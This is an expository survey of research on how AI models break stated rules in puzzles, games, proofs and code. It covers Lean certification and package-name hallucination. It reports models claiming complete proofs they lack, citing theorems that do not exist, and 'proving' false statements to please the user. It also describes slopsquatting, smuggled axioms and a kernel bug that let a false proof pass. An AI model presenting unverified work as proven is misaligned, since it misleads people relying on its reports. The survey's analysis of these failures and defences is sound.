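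Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the solutions are too long to write out. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the resulting position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long outputs can't be the whole explanation. The change may also have made the task harder in another way, since the model had to work out from the position alone which part of the solution it had reached. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse. Their moves were mostly legal, but they moved disks back and forth without ever finishing.

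On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini did much better than the earlier results suggested. With a boat for four, it reliably got 100 pairs across, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This needs only one repeated pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. That pattern doesn't work with a boat for three, and Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat of that size. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

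A later experiment offers a different explanation for the Hanoi failures. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, used ten disks with shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and asked for only the first $c$ moves. The prompt included a simple method for finding which disk to move, by writing the move number in binary and locating the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became less accurate as $c$ grew.

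Raju and Netrapalli argue that a transformer picks out the relevant parts of a long, repetitive text slightly imprecisely, and that these small errors add up until one of them tips the model into a wrong token. Because the errors share a cause, they grow together. If the accumulated error can point in two directions, their formula for the chance of a flawless answer reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

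where $r$ measures the noise. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of answers right at some length. At twice that length, the formula gives 44 percent, whereas independent errors would give 81 percent. This matches the pattern in the results of Shojaee and colleagues, where errors per move became more common in longer solutions.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts in all. It fitted most of them but failed for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The good fits are only modest support for the mechanism, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and a version in which the errors accumulate independently fitted about as well.

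The dispute leaves a narrower result than the original headline. Reasoning models of early 2025 broke rules that were in the prompt, in solutions short enough to write out and with a correct algorithm available. Ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain the errors. The result doesn't show that the models couldn't reason, and someone who wanted the puzzle solved could have asked for a program instead.

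There is less evidence about newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle with the rules in the prompt. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50 percent, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. The six included older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the overall pattern is weak evidence about the newest ones. As printed, the rule checker for Checker Jumping is also too lenient, because it accepts a jump over a checker of either colour when the rules allow only jumps over the opposite colour. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026.

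### Games written as logical rules

The Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle, and models may rely on what they remember of it. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested models on a much wider range of rules, using 35 games from chess and checkers to versions of Pac-Man and Snake. All were written in the Game Description Language, a logic language designed for programs that must play games they have never seen. Each game's description defines the starting position, the legal moves and the effect of each move, so an interpreter can compute the correct answer to any question about them.

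Four models received the rules of a game and did four tasks. The table gives the average percentage of answers that were exactly right. Unreadable answers count as wrong.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 31.3 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 95.6 |
| List every legal move | 14.1 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 83.9 |
| Give the position after five moves | 13.3 | 38.9 | 59.1 | 73.4 |
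| Choose five legal moves and give the final position | 9.6 | 34.7 | 46.9 | 65.3 |

The strongest model made few mistakes when applying a rule once, even in games with complicated rules. Its accuracy fell when it had to apply the rules several times in a row, as expected if state tracking is the difficulty. It was also worse at finding all the legal moves than at carrying out one.

Chess was especially hard in the second task. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the complete list of legal moves for 15 percent of the positions, and the other models never did. These figures don't measure how often the models proposed illegal moves, since a list can also fail by omitting a legal move, which breaks no rule. The researchers also measured overlap, the number of moves on both the model's list and the correct list divided by the number on either. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.78 in chess. If a position has 30 legal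 moves, a list that omits four and adds four illegal ones scores about that.

In the last task, any illegal move reduced the overlap score to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.915 in chess, so at most 8.5 percent of its five-move sequences contained an illegal move, but only 10 percent of its answers were completely right. It usually chose legal moves from the starting position and then made some mistake in describing the resulting position.

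Świechowski and colleagues also tested whether models follow the written rules or rely on words such as "capture" and "rook". They replaced such terms with numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words or random strings, and left the logic unchanged. On the five-move task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 73.4 percent to 64.3 percent with random strings, 58.3 percent with placeholders and 52.3 percent with dictionary words. Dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest" probably lowered accuracy the most because their ordinary meanings interfered.

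The researchers describe the overall loss as mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, but GPT-OSS 120B lost most of its ability to do the task, dropping from 38.9 percent to between 1.4 and 8.3 percent. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original and placeholder names grew from about 9 points after one move to 18 after ten. The results resemble those of Pleiss and colleagues on random chessboards. Familiar settings help models follow rules that don't depend on those settings, and stronger models need that help less.

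Even the two Gemini models made several kinds of error. In a game called Battlebrushes, they sometimes proposed diagonal moves, although players may move only up, down, left or right. The rule for legal moves requires the target square to be "adjacent", which separate rules define. A model that uses the everyday meaning of the word could easily include diagonals.

In another game, Farmers, a fact carries over to the next position only if a rule carries it over, and the game's author left out the rules that preserve a player's other goods when the player buys or grows something. Under the rules as written, those goods vanish. The models applied the missing rules without saying so, and the players kept their goods. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the omission, so it could distinguish the written game from the sensible one.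 A human player would probably make the same correction, and many would call it good judgement. But it is an error for someone who needs the consequences of the rules as written, such as a lawyer or a programmer looking for a bug, and a fluent answer would hide it from them.

Format errors explain at least one result. In Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Flash got every five-move position right, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 30 percent right. The researchers suggest that complex interactions in the game amplified early mistakes. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's overlap score was also exactly 30 percent, so every wrong answer must have scored zero, as an unreadable answer does. Elsewhere, they report that this model repeatedly broke the required syntax in Battlebrushes despite identifying the facts correctly.

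### Rules that the player has to discover

A model can't be ignorant of rules in its prompt, but advice often concerns situations where nobody has written the rules down. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built *Hero's Journey*, a text adventure that separately tests whether a model can state a hidden rule and whether it can use it. Models read accounts of earlier adventures and have to infer, for example, that a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it and the guardian's role determines the weapon's colour. They then have to fetch the right weapon for a new guardian, within a limited number of attempts, and state the rule.

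On average, people beat the strongest model by 13 percent at acting on the rule and by 30 percent at stating it. Only seven people took part, and the two scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, stating the rule was not the easy part here, unlike in the experiments by Mancoridis and colleagues. This is probably because a model's training text contains many definitions of slant rhyme but no mention of an invented guardian's weakness.

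In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied how a model arrives at such rules through play. They used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small visual games that come with no explanation of the rules or the goal. A compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next played the games. It received images of the board and could write Python code to examine earlier positions and make moves.

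In one of the games, LS20, the player must make a key match a picture at the goal. Some floor tiles turn the key, and others change its colour or shape. When the colour tile first appeared, on level 3, the model named it in all four published plays, once as a "color wheel". In three of them, it still walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player stepped on the colour tile before the tile that turns the key. Six of the seven people finished all seven levels, while the model's plays ended on levels 4, 5, 5 and 6.

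The model could also state a precise rule that its own measurements contradicted. In one play, it printed 17 measurements of a bar that shows how many moves remain. Eight suggested that each move uses four cells of the bar, and three contradicted this. The model still used the four-cell rule in a route search, which calculated that a 45-action plan would leave eight cells to spare. The game ended at action 22.

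Aioanei and colleagues think people differ in "momentum", their term for the tendency to keep investigating an unexplained event even when the goal is already within reach. In 9 of 18 human games, the player turned the key a second time before entering the goal, which undid the match but gave another look at how the tile works. The model did this in one of four similar plays. In another of the four, it wrongly concluded that it had collected the tile, went straight to the goal and succeeded. It corrected the mistake only later.

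This is weak evidence for a difference in curiosity, because the model played only four times and the 18 human games include only completed ones. Other figures in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. In the six complete recordings from the current version of the game, five players touched the turning tile exactly once on the first level, while the model touched it five or more times in three of its four plays. In at least two of those plays, it did so because it mistook the matching key for the end of the level.

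To measure testing more broadly, the researchers had AI models read 50 failed plays, with the games' source code for reference. The model playing stated a candidate rule in all 50. It properly tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, partly tested it in 25 and didn't test it in 14. A second, blind reading of 32 of these plays found a test in 21, while the first reading had found one in only 8 of the same 32. So the model often relied on rules it hadn't properly tested, but how often depends heavily on what the reader counts as a test.

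At points where the model had misread its own data, the researchers either gave it the correct fact or advised it to check its work. In one game, the model's next step agreed with a successful play in 15 of 16 replies when it was given the fact, 3 of 16 when it was advised to check, and about half when it had no help. The model could use the fact, but the advice did not help the model find it.

In another game, the researchers added an automatic note whenever a colour had appeared on the board and disappeared between two of the images the model received. They restarted failed plays from a chosen point, and the model completed the level in 17 of 20 attempts with the note and 9 of 20 without it. But they had designed the note after seeing the model miss a colour in this same game, and it made no difference at points in three other games.

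The restarts also show that a single failure can be misleading. When restarted without help from four points in failed plays, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts. A useless remedy tried once at each point would therefore have seemed to work about half the time.

Training the model to check its rules made its play worse. The researchers trained it on 736 replies that each contained a check, such as comparing a predicted position with the recorded one. On 30 new games, the share of stated rules that it checked in code rose from 18 to 82 percent, but the number of levels it completed fell from 141 to 55. Its replies had become more than three times as long, but the time limit per game stayed the same. The model also had no training examples that skipped the check, from which it could have learned when checking isn't worth the time.

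## Mathematics: invalid proofs and computer-checked ones

A simulator can find the first wrong move in a puzzle solution, but it takes a trained reader to find the first wrong step in a prose proof, where an invalid line can look exactly like a valid one.

Suppose a model offers a proof that if $a^2 - b^2 = a - b$, then $a + b = 1$. It factors the left side, which gives

$$(a+b)(a-b) = a-b$$

and then divides both sides by $a-b$. The result holds for 3 and −2, and for every other pair of different numbers that satisfies the equation, so a few quick tests would probably not expose the mistake. But if $a$ and $b$ are both 3, the first equation holds (both sides are 0) and the sum is 6. Dividing by $a-b$ is valid only when $a-b$ isn't zero, and the proof ignores that case. The correct conclusion is that either $a+b=1$ or $a=b$.

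### Olympiad proofs in 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives strong high-school students six problems, each worth seven points, that require full proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had eleven reasoning models attempt each 2025 problem four times. The researchers began testing within hours of the problems' release and added newer models later. Two graders marked each solution, and all the graders had competed for a place on their countries' international olympiad teams.

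The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions was perfect. The higher scores may be slightly inflated, because three of the top four models came out after the problems were public.

The graders recorded the first serious error in each solution. The most common errors were in logic, such as unjustified steps, and arithmetic errors were rare. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models also generalized from patterns in small cases without proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders couldn't find, and did so in all four of its attempts at Problem 6.

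One of Claude 3.7's attempts at Problem 2 contains a logical error that is easy to miss. The argument requires choosing $k$ real roots of a polynomial so that the product $(x-s_1)\cdots(x-s_k)$ has no zero coefficients. Claude fixed all but the last root and considered two candidates for it. It assumed that both candidates make the *same* coefficient zero, derived a consequence, wrote "Continuing this logic", and concluded that some choice of the last root always works.

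A small example shows that this is wrong. Let the polynomial have roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, let $k$ be 3, and fix the roots 1 and 2. The two candidates then give

$$(x-1)(x-2)(x+3) = x^3 - 7x + 6$$

$$(x-1)(x-2)\left(x+\tfrac{2}{3}\right) = x^3 - \tfrac{7}{3}x^2 + \tfrac{4}{3}$$

The first product has no $x^2$ term and the second has no $x$ term, so both candidates fail, but at different coefficients. The theorem is still true, because the roots 1, −3 and −2/3 work together. The algebra in Claude's answer was also sound, but the proof was invalid.

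The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, though in two attempts at Problem 2, o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. Petrov and colleagues contrast this with human contestants, who usually know whether they have solved a problem. The marking scheme may have contributed to the models' claims, since it gave points for progress and took none away for a false claim.

The researchers also tried replacing the human graders with models, which received the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table gives average totals out of 42 for some of the models.

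| Solutions by | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |

o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, which had earned almost nothing from the human graders. Asking one of these models whether another's proof was correct would therefore have been poor protection.

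These scores were soon out of date. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also requires full proofs. The same month, Huang and Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 10.3 points on the USAMO, could also win gold at the IMO when it repeatedly checked and revised its own solutions.

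*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a much larger version of this self-checking for the open model Nemotron. In one configuration, the model writes 128 proofs and judges each of them 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the judgements are readable and all the readable ones give it full marks. Otherwise, the model revises its 32 best proofs, for up to eight rounds in all. If no proof has passed by then, the system returns its highest-ranked one anyway. That makes sense in a competition with no penalty for wrong proofs, but anyone relying on the proof would want to know that it had failed the system's own check.

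### Proofs of false theorems

Claude's proof was flawed, but the statement it was meant to prove was true. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested what happens when the statement is false. They took problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn them into plausible false statements, which an IMO medallist then checked and refined. For instance, USAMO Problem 2 is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version is to prove that it has none. The final set contains 501 statements.

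A model failed if it presented a proof of the false statement without identifying the flaw. A majority vote over five calls to GPT-5-mini decided whether each answer failed. This is easier than grading a proof, because the judge has the original problem and only has to check how the answer treats the false statement. The verdicts matched human labels on 95 percent of 240 sampled answers.

The next table gives the percentage of false statements that models "proved". The last two columns cover only the 318 problems that originally asked for a proof, split by whether the model had solved the original version.

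| Model | All false statements | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1 | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Grok 4 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| o4-mini | 46.3 | 37.1 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1 | 57.3 | 70.5 |

Most models were more likely to "prove" a false statement when they couldn't solve the true version, which is when a user would most need a warning. But GPT-5 still "proved" about a fifth of the false statements whose true versions it had solved, so a lack of mathematical ability can't fully explain the invalid proofs.

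The researchers attribute the failures to *sycophancy*, the tendency to accept whatever the user claims. As evidence, they asked the small model Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it attempted the proof 97.7 percent of the time. They conclude that the request determines what the model tries to prove. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model could distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Qwen3-4B solved only about a third of the original problems, and it could have attempted either proof without being able to tell which was possible.

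Better evidence comes from a test in which DeepSeek-V3.1 was told to check whether the problem was correct before solving it. Its failure rate fell by 34.4 percentage points, roughly half, so much of its failure must have come from assuming the statement was true. An exam candidate would probably assume the same, since "prove that" normally introduces something true. *BrokenMath* has no human comparison, so it can't show how often people would go on to write a convincing proof of something false.

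The same group's later benchmark, BrokenArXiv, uses research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that its false statements are earlier conjectures or predictions that a new paper has refuted. They are more realistic than altered competition problems because mathematicians had seriously considered them. The scoring distinguishes answers that claim a proof from those that change the statement without saying so, admit they are incomplete, or reject the claim.

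### Research problems judged by specialists

Competition problems have known solutions of a familiar kind. *First Proof* (2026) proposed a test using questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research and had no answers on the internet yet. The organisers published the first ten questions in February 2026 but did not formally grade the answers.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of ten problems, for which the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The referees accepted at least one solution to seven of the problems, sometimes with minor corrections. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best system with solving six or seven. The problems were harder for AI than typical research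 questions, because the organisers had tried several leading models on them beforehand and none had solved any.

The referees repeatedly found that solutions treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions cited "standard arguments" for a crucial claim, and others cited papers that did not contain the result. A reader may take the careful routine parts as a sign that the rest is careful too.

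In an extreme case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered Problem 4 by quoting a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, then deducing the answer in a few lines. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, the same model claimed a complete proof but misquoted a known result as holding *everywhere*, when it holds *almost everywhere*. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions on a set of measure zero, and those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-specialist would have trouble isolating the mistake.

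The models acknowledged gaps in their failed solutions more often than in 2025. The referees rejected 13 submissions on the first six problems and described at least four of them as openly incomplete in their summaries. One of those four made real progress on Problem 4 and included a clear statement that the main result was unproved.

First Proof (2026) then introduced negative marks for the third batch, in October 2026, to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong answer. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a missing answer scored zero. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one gains, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. This resembles the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a fairly low threshold for answering.

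| System | Main model or models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The models are those listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the scores for MerLean, Siege and Humanize. Siege submitted nothing on five problems, and three of its five submissions were correct. GPT-6 Astra submitted ten and got seven right. These counts are too small to show that Siege's submissions were less reliable, but its users would at least have known that the five problems without submissions were unsolved.

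Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Citations had also improved, but the referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil got better results but cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

Graders make mistakes too. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), a test by Chandra and colleagues of research calculations in theoretical physics, several answers that graders had marked wrong turned out to be right. Errors can also survive for years in published work. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for one part of that very long proof, which they had to work around with a different argument.

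### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, an author must state every assumption and justify every step in a form that a program can check. Each rule of inference specifies exactly what it needs, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't supply it. The valid version of the proof about $a+b=1$ looks like this:

```
example (a b : ℝ) (h : (a + b) * (a - b) = 1 * (a - b))
    (h0 : a - b ≠ 0) : a + b = 1 :=
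  mul_right_cancel₀ h0 h
```

The first line introduces two real numbers and the factored equation, named `h`. The second adds the assumption `h0`, that $a-b$ is not zero, and states the conclusion. The last line applies the cancellation rule, which requires both `h0` and `h`. Without `h0`, the author would have to prove from the equation alone that $a-b$ is not zero, which is impossible. The invalid proof therefore fails at the cancellation step, however natural that step sounds in prose.

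People writing proofs in Lean can build on its mathematical library, Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Even so, translating a long proof used to be extremely slow. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, estimates that the formal version of that proof took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean produced in 11 days.

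Individual mathematicians can now do smaller jobs themselves. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can use to check their own papers. Models can also search for new proofs by proposing Lean code and having Lean test it. The best such system in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

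### What people still have to check

People still have to check what the formal statement means, and mistakes in it can be hard to spot. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The statement is false, so nobody could prove it in Lean.

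Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. If the author accidentally includes an assumption that no number satisfies, the theorem becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that establishes nothing of interest.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI and not yet in Mathlib. In mid-November 2026, the Xena blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The blogger argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

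One paper in OpenAI's October 2026 release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code leaves out this main result. The code's main theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily overestimate what Lean had checked.

A few days after that release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs in *On mass-produced math*. Xena points out that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean catches errors, because about 55 percent of all the papers had no Lean code, and three papers picked at random would all lack it about 17 percent of the time. The three withdrawals also had the same cause, a sign error, so they are hardly independent.

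People also need to know which *axioms*, or statements accepted without proof, the code uses. An author could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and a reader could easily miss this in millions of lines of AI-written code. A program called Comparator guards against it by comparing the final theorem with a separately written statement and rejecting any axiom not on an approved list. Its example in Lean's online package catalogue allows three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice.

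Lean's *kernel*, the part that checks proofs, is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. The developers released a fix an hour after that report, according to their account in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

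The remedy is to use several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. Lean's Kernel Arena tests such checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them primarily by how few invalid proofs they accept.

### The certification of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis says that every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in the day that the Lean and Mathlib communities took to certify it.

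They didn't have to read it, because the statement was already in Mathlib, and human experts had written and vetted it well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, July 2025) had described it. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a wording that happened to be easier to prove.

The communities next checked whether the 17 million lines proved that statement, since somebody could in principle have changed a definition deep in the code so that "Riemann hypothesis" meant something else. They wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, then used two independent tools, one of them Comparator, to confirm that the statement matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.

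Dozens of people also compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the raw proof. This took about 100 gigabytes of memory, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report. Several programs then checked the raw proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file. One, written in the programming language Rust, took under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took a little over three.

The checkers received only this file, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, also have formal proofs that they can never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" was in one kernel's handling of a particular kind of definition. A proof that exploited a bug of that sort would now have to pass all of these programs.

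None of these checks depends on how confident Claude sounded, on Alpöge's reputation, or on anyone understanding the argument. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers. An explanation written by a model would be ordinary prose, which the certificate does not cover.

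## Code: errors that compilers, package registries and tests reveal

Few programs come with a formal proof of the kind that Lean checked for the Riemann hypothesis. Programmers mostly rely on weaker checks, each of which establishes something the previous one doesn't. First, the code has to parse, meaning it follows the programming language's grammar. Its types have to agree, so that no function gets text where it needs a number. The libraries and functions it names have to exist. Then it has to pass its tests and, finally, do what the user asked.

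Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the three highest scores in a list and leaves the list unchanged. The only test checks that the function returns 9, 7 and 5 when given the scores 5, 9, 1 and 7. Each attempt in the table passes one more check than the attempt above it.

| Attempt | First check it fails |
|---|---|
| `return heapq.nlargest(3, scores` | Grammar: the closing bracket is missing |
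| `return heapq.nlargest("3", scores)` | Types: `"3"` is text, not a number |
| `return heapq.largest(3, scores)` | Names: the `heapq` library has no function `largest` |
| `return sorted(scores)[:3]` | Tests: it returns the three lowest scores |
| `scores.sort(reverse=True); return scores[:3]` | The request: it reorders the user's list |

The last attempt passes because the test checks only the answer, not what happened to the list. Rust's compiler performs the first three checks before a program runs. Python checks only the grammar in advance and reports the other errors when it reaches the faulty line, so a wrong name in rarely used code can go unnoticed for a long time.

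*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) compares a syntax error to a grammatical mistake in ordinary language and uses "hallucination" only for code that contradicts outside facts, such as which functions a library contains. Invented names are the kind of error that Kalai and Vempala's argument about birthdays would predict.

### Invented packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early study of invented package names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the requests were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers and asked each model which packages its code and the task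 required. They then looked up every name in lists from PyPI and npm, the main registries for the two languages.

Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7 percent named a package that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2 percent for the commercial models, all of them OpenAI's GPT models, and 21.7 percent for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59 percent.

Most of the invented names were not typing errors, since only 13.4 percent of the distinct Python names were within two characters of a real one. Another 8.7 percent or so were the names of real JavaScript packages.

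Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times with four of the models, to see whether the same false names recurred. In 43 percent of cases the name came back all ten times, and in 39 percent it never did. Many of these names are therefore the model's most probable answer rather than unlucky random choices, and choosing tokens more conservatively didn't reduce them.

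The four models also had to classify names as valid or invalid Python packages. Three of them identified the names they had made up with over 75 percent accuracy, while CodeLlama classified most names as valid. So a model can recommend a package that doesn't exist and then correctly identify it as nonexistent when asked, much as GPT-4o could reject its own failed rhyme.

When DeepSeek Coder checked its own package names and rewrote its answer up to five times, its rate of invented packages fell only from 16.1 to 13.0 percent. Retraining it on valid answers lowered the rate to 2.7 percent, but the share of problems it solved on a standard coding test fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking nonexistent package names during generation, a form of constrained decoding.

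All these rates depend on what counts as a package. Python comes with a standard library, much of which is not listed on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found an average Python rate of 24.7 percent. Counting standard-library names as invented would have raised it to 32.3 percent. Adding relevant search results to the prompt lowered the rate from 24.7 to 11.5 percent.

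### Why a repeated false name is a security risk

An invented package name usually does little harm while it is unregistered, because the install command fails and the programmer notices. But anyone can publish on PyPI or npm, and if somebody publishes malicious code under that name, the same command installs it without an error message. A name that a model invents repeatedly is more attractive to an attacker than a one-off error because it will reach many programmers. Nesbitt (2025) traces the word for this attack, *slopsquatting*, to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025.

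The attack also defeats the obvious rule checker, a registry lookup, because the lookup shows whether a package exists, and after the attack the package does exist. Spracklen and colleagues therefore consider a simple lookup an ineffective defence.

An invented package name can spread without an attacker. According to the security company Aikido, one of its researchers registered the npm name `react-codeshift` in January 2026 after finding that AI agents were trying to use it. A model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, known as skills, which nobody seems to have tested. Models also invent names for skills themselves. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models repeated some of these names up to 78% of the time, and that unrelated models invented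 the same ones.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tracked 2,282 package names invented by language models over about six months. People registered 25 of them, or about 1 percent, and at least one of the new packages carried malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

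### Newer models and agents

In April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, the prompts used by Spracklen and colleagues. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, and between 2.2 and 3.4 percent of their answers contained at least one invented package. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

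These figures are similar to those of the GPT models in the earlier study, but the newer models were measured with a method that gives lower rates. Churilov checked names against the live registries and excluded correct code in which a module and its package have different names, such as `import yaml`, which uses the package PyYAML. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Under the older method, the 2026 models have rates of 4.6 to 6.1 percent, compared with 3.6 to 5.8 percent for the GPT models two years before. The results on these prompts show no sign that commercial models improved. The clearest change is that DeepSeek's open model is now level with them.

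The test was also hard in some respects. The models had no access to the registries, GPT-5.4-mini ran at minimal reasoning effort, and the two Claude models ran without extended thinking. Stronger models have appeared since.

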